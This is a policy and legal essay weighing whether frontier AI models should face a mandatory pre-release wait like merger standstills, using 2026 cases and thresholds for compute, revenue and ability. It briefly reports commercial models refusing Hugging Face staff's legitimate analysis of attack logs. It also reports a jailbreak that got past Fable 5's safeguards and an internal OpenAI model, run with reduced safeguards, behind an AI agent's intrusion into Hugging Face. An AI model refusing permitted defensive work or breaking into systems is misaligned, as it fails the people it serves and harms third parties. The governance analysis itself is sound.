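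Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, again by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. It is hard to tell which of these steps satisfied the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once they had resolved their security concerns, but the reporters could not establish what that required.

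Anthropic complied immediately but objected to the decision. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, all new frontier releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

### Whether access to a model is an export

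Export control law was an awkward basis for the directive. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, whatever they meant to do with the models.

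A person who uses a hosted model gets its answers but not its weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that giving access to Fable 5 could amount to giving away its technology, because someone could train a new model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay gives a reason to doubt this argument. The same regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

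A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which would let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

Even if the directive was lawful, export control is a poor substitute for a duty to wait. It restricts who may receive a technology, so a developer able to check nationality could have kept serving Americans. It may also fail against an open-weight release because, according to the Harvard essay, the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. Merger law avoids this difficulty by forbidding the parties to close a deal until the waiting period ends, whoever the buyer is.

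### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to limit the release. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available.

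No statute or order required OpenAI to agree, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary. But Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think the government could do the same to GPT-5.6. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if developers did not follow the process in the executive order.

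The first customers were about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted names and officials responded to them. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would vet each customer or that the first group would be so small. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. OpenAI agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

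CAISI carried out more tests during the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company's own tests had found that the strongest version, Sol, could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI also used the limited release to check whether its safeguards got in the way of customers' ordinary work, which it could not have done under a strict standstill because no customers would have been using the model.

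The administration approved a wide release on 7 July, and the public got the model two days later, after a limited stage of 13 days. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts anyway, so the government's request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not name the changes, which could have been important fixes to the safeguards or minor adjustments.

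Not everyone who had used the model was on the approved list. After the public launch, the head of another AI company said he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months". A law that made developers wait for review before giving a model to anyone outside the company would have required the review to start much earlier.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Both companies had hoped for a regular process to replace these negotiations. The administration finished the order's voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan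 to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the administration planned to exempt cheaper open models, one of the few known details of the framework.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the text of its AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Stan (2026) explains their complaint that secrecy entrenches the largest developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had shown the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A large laboratory could therefore plan its tests and launch dates around the rules, while a smaller competitor would have to guess whether they applied to its next model.

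The exemption for cheaper open models might spare many small developers from review. But a developer near the boundary needs to know where it lies, probably before committing money to training. Merger law sets public filing thresholds for much the same reason.

The administration has not given a clear public reason for the secrecy. One reason may be that the order classifies the cyber benchmarks, since publishing the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them or show an attacker which abilities worry the government. But the order does not call for classifying the framework itself, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how a developer applies or how long the review takes. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for the text in October. A week later, *The Many Open Questions*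 (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

AI companies had signed a separate set of voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover the companies' general risk management and do not delay the release of any particular model.

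### How far the two cases resemble a standstill

The Anthropic case is more like the British practice of freezing a completed merger than a wait before closing. Business customers that had connected their software to Fable 5 lost the service without warning and had to find a substitute. A wait before launch would have spared them this, because no business would have depended on the model yet. This is probably the best argument for a standstill from the summer's events.

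But a wait probably would not have caught the jailbreak. Government and private testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's finding led to the directive. A regulator with a formal 30-day review might have cleared the model and then heard about the same jailbreak in the first week after release. It would still have needed the power to act then, and a test of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify using that power.

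The delays of 18 and 13 days are a weak guide to how long a statutory review should take. Both reviews focused on cybersecurity, had the attention of senior officials, and followed earlier contact between the company and the government. The government had about six weeks with GPT-5.6 before approving it, counting from OpenAI's first previews. A regulator examining several models at once, and for more kinds of risk, could easily need longer.

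Neither company refused to wait, so these cases don't show what would happen if a developer did. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly, and OpenAI wanted permission for a broad launch. Both also hosted their models, so they could limit or cut off access at any time. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have complied with the June directive.

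## Deciding whether a duty to wait suits AI models

Merger authorities review deals before completion because a completed merger is hard to undo. Selling off a division afterward rarely restores the competitor that the merger eliminated. Dale Collins, who teaches merger law at Georgetown, notes that companies usually have to make such sales quickly, on fire-sale terms, to one of the few buyers the agency will accept.

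US agencies can still challenge completed mergers (Kelley Drye, *Consummated Mergers Caught in FTC Net*, 2006), but the Washington Legal Foundation (2020) argues that review before closing is more efficient. Wolters Kluwer's *Unwinding Investigated Consummated Mergers* points out that companies also benefit, because after review they are nearly certain the agencies won't try to undo the deal later. Even companies that have to abandon a deal avoid the cost of unwinding it.

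This argument applies to AI only if remedies after release would come too late and reviewers could learn something useful during the wait.

### Whether anyone can undo a release

Much of the debate about AI goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. It gives three reasons for regulating frontier models before harm occurs: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail once a model is in use, and models spread quickly to people no regulator can reach.

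The argument for waiting is strongest for published weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. So even a restricted release of weights may amount to publication. Medicines are easier to recall. *Certified Safe* tells how a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Inspectors cannot do that with a file that thousands of strangers have copied. Publishing weights is also harder to undo than a merger, so on this point the case for waiting is stronger for AI than for the merging companies that already have to wait.

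A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot take back the attack code a customer has already written with it. Others may also have copied some of the model's ability by training on its answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a copy on answers from an OpenAI model, although the copy fell short of the original. How much a wait adds depends mainly on how fast the harm happens. Cutting off access can stop a fraud campaign that builds up over weeks, but the developer would not have time to notice and stop someone who needs only one afternoon of help with a pathogen.

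AI models can cause harm through internal use, before they are released. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model as the main cause, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). OpenAI had been running the model with reduced safeguards to test its hacking ability. A duty to wait before release would not have applied to this test. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, criticises the bill of that name for the same gap, since the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. Thieves can also steal a model before release, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence for deployment alone might be inadequate.

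Extending the wait to internal use would not fully solve this. Reviewers have to run a model to test it, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened during tests, so the law would also need rules on containment during testing. Reviewers could instead start with documents. A stricter version of the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would require a developer to submit a structured safety argument before training, covering the model's expected abilities, protection against theft and testing plans. That review would put nobody at risk, but it would depend on predictions about a model that does not exist yet.

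### How models differ from mergers

A merger closes once, whereas developers keep updating their models, and a model can become more capable even if its weights stay the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, which answers many questions better when it has more computing time. The software around a model also affects its capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large AI developers as organisations rather than particular models.

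This is a good objection to any scheme that certifies a model as safe permanently. It is a weaker objection to a waiting period, which can apply to major releases and exempt routine updates. Merger authorities similarly do not review every contract that two companies sign after they combine. A cleared model could still become dangerous once somebody connects it to better tools, so the authority would need a way to act after the wait ends.

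Antitrust also has a settled legal test. The Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits deals that may substantially lessen competition, and courts have spent decades working out what that means. AI has no equivalent test. *Certified Safe* favours requiring approval but calls the lack of an adequate list of requirements perhaps the most threatening challenge to it. The American rules for large passenger aircraft contain thousands of specific conditions, based on decades of flights and accidents. AI benchmarks tend to become useless within a few years as models master them, and a list of known threats would miss unforeseen ones.

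Some critics doubt that any list would be enough. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that many of the most serious harms come from how people adapt to a system and how it interacts with other systems, which an examination before release cannot predict. Anderljung and colleagues quote a similar remark from a developer, Dario Amodei, that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

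But a waiting period does not require a complete test of safety. American merger agencies never certify that a deal is harmless, and an AI reviewer would not have to certify models either. It could check for a few dangerous abilities that it knows how to measure, such as helping with biological weapons, and allow the release when the waiting period ends. It would miss harms that emerge only from mass use, but a longer wait would not help much with those.

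*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes this trade-off mathematically. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, nobody knows which, and its scale can only go up. People learn about it by scaling it up, which may lock in a bad technology, and by letting time pass, which delays the gains from a good one. The company cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on scale that changes as public evidence comes in gives society the best guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. Roughly, a company that chooses to stay below the cap does so because it sees value in caution, and society gains at least as much from that caution.

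A standstill is a crude version of such a cap, since it allows no release for a month and then unlimited release. The result fits a staged release better, with access widening as testers and early users report what they find. The authors do not call for an immediate halt either. They think the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because later models caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion.

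Waiting also postpones good uses of a model, including defensive ones. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. An intelligence service might steal the weights or use a foreign model while a small hospital's security staff go without. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives them an advantage.

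Commey's objection is much stronger against long restrictions than against short ones. Commey's baseline assumes, without measuring it, that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. At those rates, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. After 30 days, only about 7.5% of the attackers and 5.6% of the defenders would have one, so a month's wait would hold back both groups almost equally.

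Defenders gain more if a few of them can use the model during the wait. In Commey's model, the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the attackers' yearly rate of finding substitutes and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's assumed values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, the chance is about 18% for 30 days and 42% for 90 days. Under a standstill that barred all outside access it would be zero.

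The Hugging Face case shows that AI models do help defenders. The company's staff first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attack because the material contained working attack commands. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines, to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They would still have had GLM 5.2 if a newer model had been subject to a 30-day wait. A wait deprives defenders only of the new model's improvement over what they already have. That improvement may be small, but after a big advance in finding software flaws it may be very large.

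Smaller countries have a further reason for caution. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. US rules could affect global risk far more because many of the leading developers are there.

A broader objection is that AI's benefits are concrete while its catastrophic risks are speculative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) answers a version of this from the legal scholar McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI now for existential risk. The paper cites the Rio Declaration, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Someone would still have to work out whether a waiting period is cost-effective.

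### A break-even calculation

On average, waiting pays if

p × q × H > c × D,

where p is the chance that the model would cause a particular harm, q is the chance that the review prevents it, H is the size of the harm, c is the daily cost of delay and D is the number of days.

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a 30-day wait costs $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. The model has a 0.1% chance of causing the harm, and the review has a 50% chance of preventing it, so the wait prevents the harm in one case in 2,000. The harm must exceed $600 billion for the wait to be worth its cost. The table gives the break-even harm for other values of p and q.

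| Chance of harm (p) | Review prevents 10% (q) | Review prevents 50% (q) | Review prevents 90% (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $30 trillion | $6 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.1% | $3 trillion | $600 billion | $333 billion |
| 1% | $300 billion | $60 billion | $33 billion |
| 10% | $30 billion | $6 billion | $3.3 billion |

People usually put the damage from NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. If a review works half the time, preventing another attack of that size would justify the wait only if p were at least about 6%, which is quite high. Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so even a small chance of preventing a comparable pandemic could justify the wait. For a harm of $1 billion, the original FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage, p times q would have to exceed 30%, which is implausible for almost any model.

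Raising either p or q tenfold cuts the break-even harm to a tenth. People who study AI risk disagree about p by much more than a factor of ten, so the formula cannot settle the argument. But q depends partly on the government, which can hire better testers. A review that almost never finds anything is hard to justify even if the danger is real.

The answer also depends on how the developer releases the model. For a hosted model, the calculation should count only the harm that a later shutdown would not prevent. If switching the model off in time would avoid four-fifths of the damage, the break-even harm rises from $600 billion to $3 trillion. Published weights get no such deduction, because the developer cannot switch them off. A legislator could reasonably require a wait only for open-weight releases, or set a much shorter wait for hosted models.

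The cost of delay is easy to overstate. Revenue that a developer loses to a competitor during the wait is not lost to society, and many users can keep working with the previous model. D should also include only the days that the duty adds. If the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days testing anyway, the break-even harm falls to $200 billion.

The benefit is just as easy to overstate if other developers will soon have the same ability. Commey reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Preventing one company's release may then only delay the harm, and the benefit depends on how defenders use the extra months.

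### Approval, stop orders, audits and liability

American drug regulation began with something close to a merger waiting period. After the 1937 poisonings, Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. According to *Certified Safe*, a stricter law came only in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects. It allowed 180 days for review and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. A waiting period for AI could likewise become stricter after a disaster, whatever its drafters intended.

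Full approval requires the developer to show that a model is safe, and it tends to take longer than a waiting period. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980. At $10 million a day, an 11-month delay would cost about $3.3 billion. If p is still 0.1%, even a perfect review would be worthwhile only for a harm above $3.3 trillion. AI reviews should be faster, since most experiments on models take far less time than clinical trials, but much of the time saved could be lost because there are no agreed requirements.

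The 2023 white paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for models at the time. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues more confidently that requiring approval would be lawful even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure would give developers enough safeguards, and that agencies could adapt the rules as the technology changed. Flexible rules would help while tests are immature, but they would also make it easier for a cautious regulator to keep asking developers for more.

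The great advantage of emergency stop orders over any general wait is that they don't delay harmless models. They suit hosted models, but for published weights the government has to issue the order before the release, and it may not know a release is coming unless developers have a duty to notify it. An authority with a standstill would still want stop orders for dangers that come to light after a review, as the Fable 5 jailbreak did.

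Audits can cover what happens between releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessments of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, covering their systems as well as the underlying models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also have regulators look at a developer's activities as a whole, such as how it protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. Such checks could catch weak security or careless internal use, which a wait tied to release would miss. But auditors and public reports cannot hold back a release by themselves, and *Certified Safe* considers disclosure and registration too weak on their own for the largest risks. Audits would still be worth having alongside a standstill, because they would produce better evidence about p and q than anyone has now.

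Liability delays no releases and leaves the decision to release a model to its developer, who knows it best. It probably works well enough for ordinary harms such as bad financial advice. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes scholars who prefer rules set in advance because such rules may prevent harm, not just compensate for it. *Certified Safe* adds that victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody understands the models well, and that a company following normal industry practice would often escape liability.

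*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for using insurers to regulate frontier AI because insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to supervise. An insurer could demand better safeguards before agreeing to cover a release. But insurers normally base their prices on past losses, and frontier AI has no record of catastrophic ones.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that policymakers often prefer to penalise harm after it occurs, but makes an exception for harms so large that nobody could pay for them. A $600 billion harm, the break-even figure in the example, would bankrupt most AI developers, so liability is weakest for the disasters that could justify making a developer wait.

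## Choosing which models must be notified

If a wait is worthwhile only when a model could do very great harm, most models should be exempt. Developers need to know early whether their model is exempt, ideally before they pay for training. Merger authorities face the same problem, because most deals are harmless and finding the harmful ones takes some work. They mostly rely on simple financial thresholds that have little to do with competition.

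### Turnover, deal size and price

The EU uses turnover to decide which mergers must be notified. According to Chambers, merging companies must notify the Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Suppose Halden, the invented compressor maker, sells €5 billion of equipment a year, half of it in the EU, and Corvo sells €300 million, all of it in the EU. They must notify unless each makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. If Corvo sold only €240 million, they would not meet this test, but they might still have to notify under a second test for companies with sales in at least three member states.

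The figures come from the last audited accounts, so the companies can usually work out quickly whether they must file. Whether they compete makes no difference. Halden would also have to file if it bought a biscuit maker with the same sales as Corvo.

In the United States, whether a merger must be notified depends first on the size of the deal. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the basic threshold at $133.9 million. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains that deals above $535.5 million need a filing whatever the size of the companies, unless an exemption applies. Between those two figures, a deal generally needs a filing only if one side has assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. The FTC adjusts all these amounts every year to track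 gross national product. The basic threshold was originally $50 million, so without the adjustments many more small deals would need a filing.

Turnover tests miss companies whose value comes from what they may sell later. A large company might buy a promising startup just to remove a future competitor, which lawyers call a killer acquisition. Germany therefore added a test in 2017 for deals worth more than €400 million. According to CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds*, the test also requires that the target be active in Germany "to a significant extent".

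The price is easy to check, but the meaning of "significant" has caused years of argument. When Meta bought Kustomer, which makes customer service software, the German cartel office cleared the deal in its first phase. Meta then challenged the procedure's fee in court, arguing in effect that it had never needed to file. A Düsseldorf court agreed in 2022, but the Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling in June 2025 and held that only negligible activity falls outside the test. Chambers reports that it remains unclear how to measure a target's German operations in cases that don't involve data processing. Chambers' *Phase Zero* says the ruling and the cartel office's reading of it made filing duties "almost impossible to assess" for expensive deals.

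A German government bill would widen the merger notification test to cover targets that are only expected to become active in Germany. The cartel office would typically look about two years ahead, according to Linklaters' *Kick off for the next German competition law reform*. Companies would have to forecast a startup's business before they knew whether to file.

India adopted a similar test in September 2024, for deals worth more than 20 billion rupees (about $209 million) where the target has substantial business operations in India. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) lists users, subscribers, data and revenue among the ways to measure those operations. Between the change and the end of 2025, the Indian authority approved 162 filings, of which about 12%, or about 20 deals, were filed under the new test, according to Legal 500's *Strengthening Merger Oversight in India*. The older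 tests would presumably have missed most of those deals, but the count doesn't show whether any of them threatened competition.

### Call-in powers and Article 22

A legislature can also keep the thresholds simple and give the authority a call-in power, which lets it review individual deals below them. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reported that nine EU countries had such powers in June and another 12 were due to get them. The official, Geoffrey Gray, called the powers "pro-business" because countries such as Ireland had raised their ordinary thresholds at the same time. Ireland received about 100 notifications in the previous year, and Gray expected the new thresholds to remove about half. Nearly every country with a call-in power, except Italy, had used it only once.

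Authorities rarely use their power to call in deals that fall below every threshold, but companies still have to plan for it. A buyer can't be sure its deal won't be called in, and it may have no way to find out by filing in advance.

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer a deal below the EU thresholds to the Commission if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens competition in their own territory. From 2021 the Commission also took the view that authorities could refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected this view in 2024, in a case about Illumina's purchase of Grail, a company with no turnover anywhere. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), companies must be able "easily to determine" whether a deal needs a review and which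 authority will carry it out.

Article 22 still applies, but more narrowly. The Commission accepts referrals from a national authority that has called in a deal under its own law, because that gives the authority power over the deal. Italy referred Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai this way. Run:ai was an AI startup whose revenues were "negligible", according to the Commission's announcement in EU Reporter. The Commission found no competition problem and cleared the deal, but Nvidia has challenged the referral at the EU's General Court, which heard the case in March 2026. In its application, published on EUR-Lex, Nvidia objects to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". If Nvidia wins, several national authorities might have to review the same deal separately.

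Lawyers disagree about how much certainty the 2024 ruling restored. McDermott's *Q2 2026 EU and UK M&A news* (2026) describes a more predictable system, because a complaint about a small deal can reach the Commission only if some national law applies. Chambers thinks the spread of call-in powers has made it impossible to rule out a review. Both seem right. Fewer deals can reach the Commission than under its 2021 policy, but a company with a small deal still can't tell in advance whether its deal will be one of them.

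Deciding late whether to review would do more harm in AI than in mergers, because calling in a model is nearly useless once the developer has published the weights. Germany's draft would add a compulsory step before filing, called "Phase 0", instead of a general call-in power. A short early notice of this kind seems a better pattern for AI, because the authority would have to decide before the release whether to review the model.

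### Compute, money and measured ability

A new model has no sales before its release, so a turnover test can measure only its developer's sales. The amount of computing used in training, usually called compute, is the closest equivalent to the price of a deal. Like a price, it roughly measures what the developer hopes to gain, and the developer knows it in advance. Lawmakers measure compute in operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

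| Test | Example | When the developer knows | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU; 10^26 in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act | Before training | Within a few years |
| Revenue or spending | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, for a "large" developer in the FRONTIER Act | From its accounts | Slowly, mainly through inflation |
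| Measured ability | The classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 | After testing, often late in development | The danger level slowly; the tests within a few years |
| Combination | Anthropic's proposal: 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Before training | As fast as its compute part |

Compute is the most predictable of these tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same figure, 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

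But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it, including some whose models are well behind the best ones. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so dangerous models can start to appear below the threshold. If, for example, better methods halved the compute required every year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take only about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. At that assumed rate, the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds would equal a little over three years of progress.

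The FRONTIER Act addresses only one of these problems. An under secretary in the Commerce Department must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, but cannot lower them. The bill also requires the under secretary to choose a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If those algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the under secretary could not meet that requirement. The FTC has less trouble with its thresholds because economic growth usually moves them up.

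The EU's AI Act is more flexible because it lets the Commission amend the compute threshold and designate a model below it as having systemic risk, much like a call-in. Under a similar rule, the duty to notify would depend partly on a decision the developer could not predict, but releasing a model before it was designated would not break the duty to wait.

Revenue and spending are easy to check, but regulators can learn very little from them about a particular model. If they were the only test, a large company would have to file for a translation tool, while a small one could release a dangerous model without notice. They make more sense as a way to spare small developers the cost of filing. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion on research but sells nothing is not "large". Anthropic (2026) would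 cover that laboratory, because its proposal requires either high revenue or high research spending.

Anthropic's version would exempt a startup that trained a very capable model for a few hundred million dollars before earning any revenue, much as turnover tests miss startups like Run:ai. A fix modeled on the American merger thresholds could require every developer to file above 10^26 operations, but only companies above Anthropic's financial limits to file between 10^25 and 10^26. A small company could still train a dangerous model below 10^26 operations without filing.

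Measured ability is the criterion closest to the actual concern, but it is hard to rely on alone because a developer may learn the result only a few weeks before a planned launch, when training is nearly complete. If the tests are classified, as under the executive order, the developer can't run them itself and has to ask others to do so. Results also depend on the tools and effort that testers put in, so two competent teams could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

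A fixed danger level, such as useful help with a biological weapon, remains meaningful as models improve, but the tests for it need replacing, and many cheap models might eventually cross it. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, when training a dangerous model takes less compute. For now, regulators could use compute and developer size to decide who must test and report, and use the results to decide which models need a full review. Developers would then know early that they might have to file, but they wouldn't know for certain until the tests were done.

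### When an update counts as a new model

In EU merger law, a company that moves from joint to sole control of a business generally has to notify again, but a purely internal reorganisation needs no filing. The test is whether control has changed, because that is what the authority reviews. For AI models, the equivalent test would be whether risk has increased, which is much harder to see from the outside.

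The FRONTIER Act's transparency reports cover new frontier models and any "substantial modification" of an existing one. The July text defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. It is sensible to include the release of weights, because releasing them can greatly increase the risk without changing the model.

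The definition works less well for upgrades. Further training could make a chatbot much better at breaking into computers, but if the company still offers it through the same app, its deployment hasn't obviously changed. The upgraded version might count as a new frontier model instead, but the bill doesn't define "new". The definition is also close to circular, because a change is substantial only if it calls for a risk assessment, and the developer needs a way to decide whether it does before assessing the risk.

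The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. Large developers would also have to publish the process they use to decide whether a modification is substantial. Relying on developers' judgment is tolerable when a substantial modification only triggers a public report. Under a standstill obligation, a developer that wrongly decided an update was not substantial and released it before review would have broken the law, a violation known in merger control as gun-jumping.

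Anthropic's rule on system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and test results, is a better starting point. A developer would publish a card for a model that is "materially more capable" in a listed area of risk than any covered model it has already deployed, or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier covered model of equal or greater ability. Both tests apply whatever the developer calls the new version.

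It would still need changes before it could trigger a duty to wait. A developer could make five updates, each scoring 8% higher than the last on some test, and treat none of them as material, though together they would raise the score by 47%. The law could prevent this by requiring each version to be compared with the last one the authority reviewed. The part about safeguards is also too broad if read literally, because it could catch a weak covered model just for having fewer safeguards than a stronger model the company had already released.

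A compute threshold creates the opposite problem. Because the FRONTIER Act counts a running total, once a base model passes 10^26 operations, every later version does too, even if the only change is to correct its spelling. The rule might also cover a two-person company that fine-tunes a published frontier model over a weekend, since the total behind the resulting model exceeds 10^26 operations, although it is arguable whether the company "trained" it.

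European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat outsiders more practically. As a rough rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few small companies could afford that much for a frontier model. The rule would not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards using little compute, but making thousands of people wait before fine-tuning a published model would be impractical. The authority should instead try such changes itself before the original developer publishes the weights.

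### Four releases from one model family

Suppose an invented company, Marlow, earns $3 billion a year from AI, spends $4 billion a year on AI research and releases four models:

- Tern 1, the base model, takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It is much more capable than Marlow's earlier models but falls below the legal danger level for hacking.
- Tern 1.1 gets another 10^24 operations of fine-tuning. It makes fewer factual mistakes and has the same safeguards.
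- Tern 1.5 gets another 4 × 10^25 operations and can now write working attacks, which puts it above the danger level.
- Tern Mini is a small new model that Marlow trains with 8 × 10^24 operations on answers from Tern 1.5. It keeps enough hacking ability to stay above the danger level, and Marlow publishes its weights.

The table shows which of these models Marlow would have to notify under each test. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic wordings trigger public reports, so the last two columns show what would happen if a legislator used those wordings for notification.

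| Model | Compute, at 10^25 or 10^26 | Developer size alone | Hacking ability | FRONTIER Act wording | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tern 1.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Tern 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Tern Mini | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

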